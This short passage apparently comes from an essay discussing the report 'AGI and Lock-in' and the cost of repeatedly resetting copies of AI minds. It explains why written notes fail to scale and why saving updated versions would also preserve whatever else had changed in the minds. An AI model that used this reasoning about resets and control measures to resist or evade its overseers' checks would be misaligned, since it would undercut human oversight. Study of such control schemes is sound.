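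Keeping the old copies alive doesn't return their experience to the team. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that constantly resetting a mind is incompatible with its acting competently in the world. Written notes help at first, but if a team resets every hour and each hour's work adds two minutes of essential reading, then after thirty resets a fresh copy would spend its whole hour catching up. Saving a new version after each important lesson would solve this, but the laboratory would also save whatever else had changed in the minds by then.
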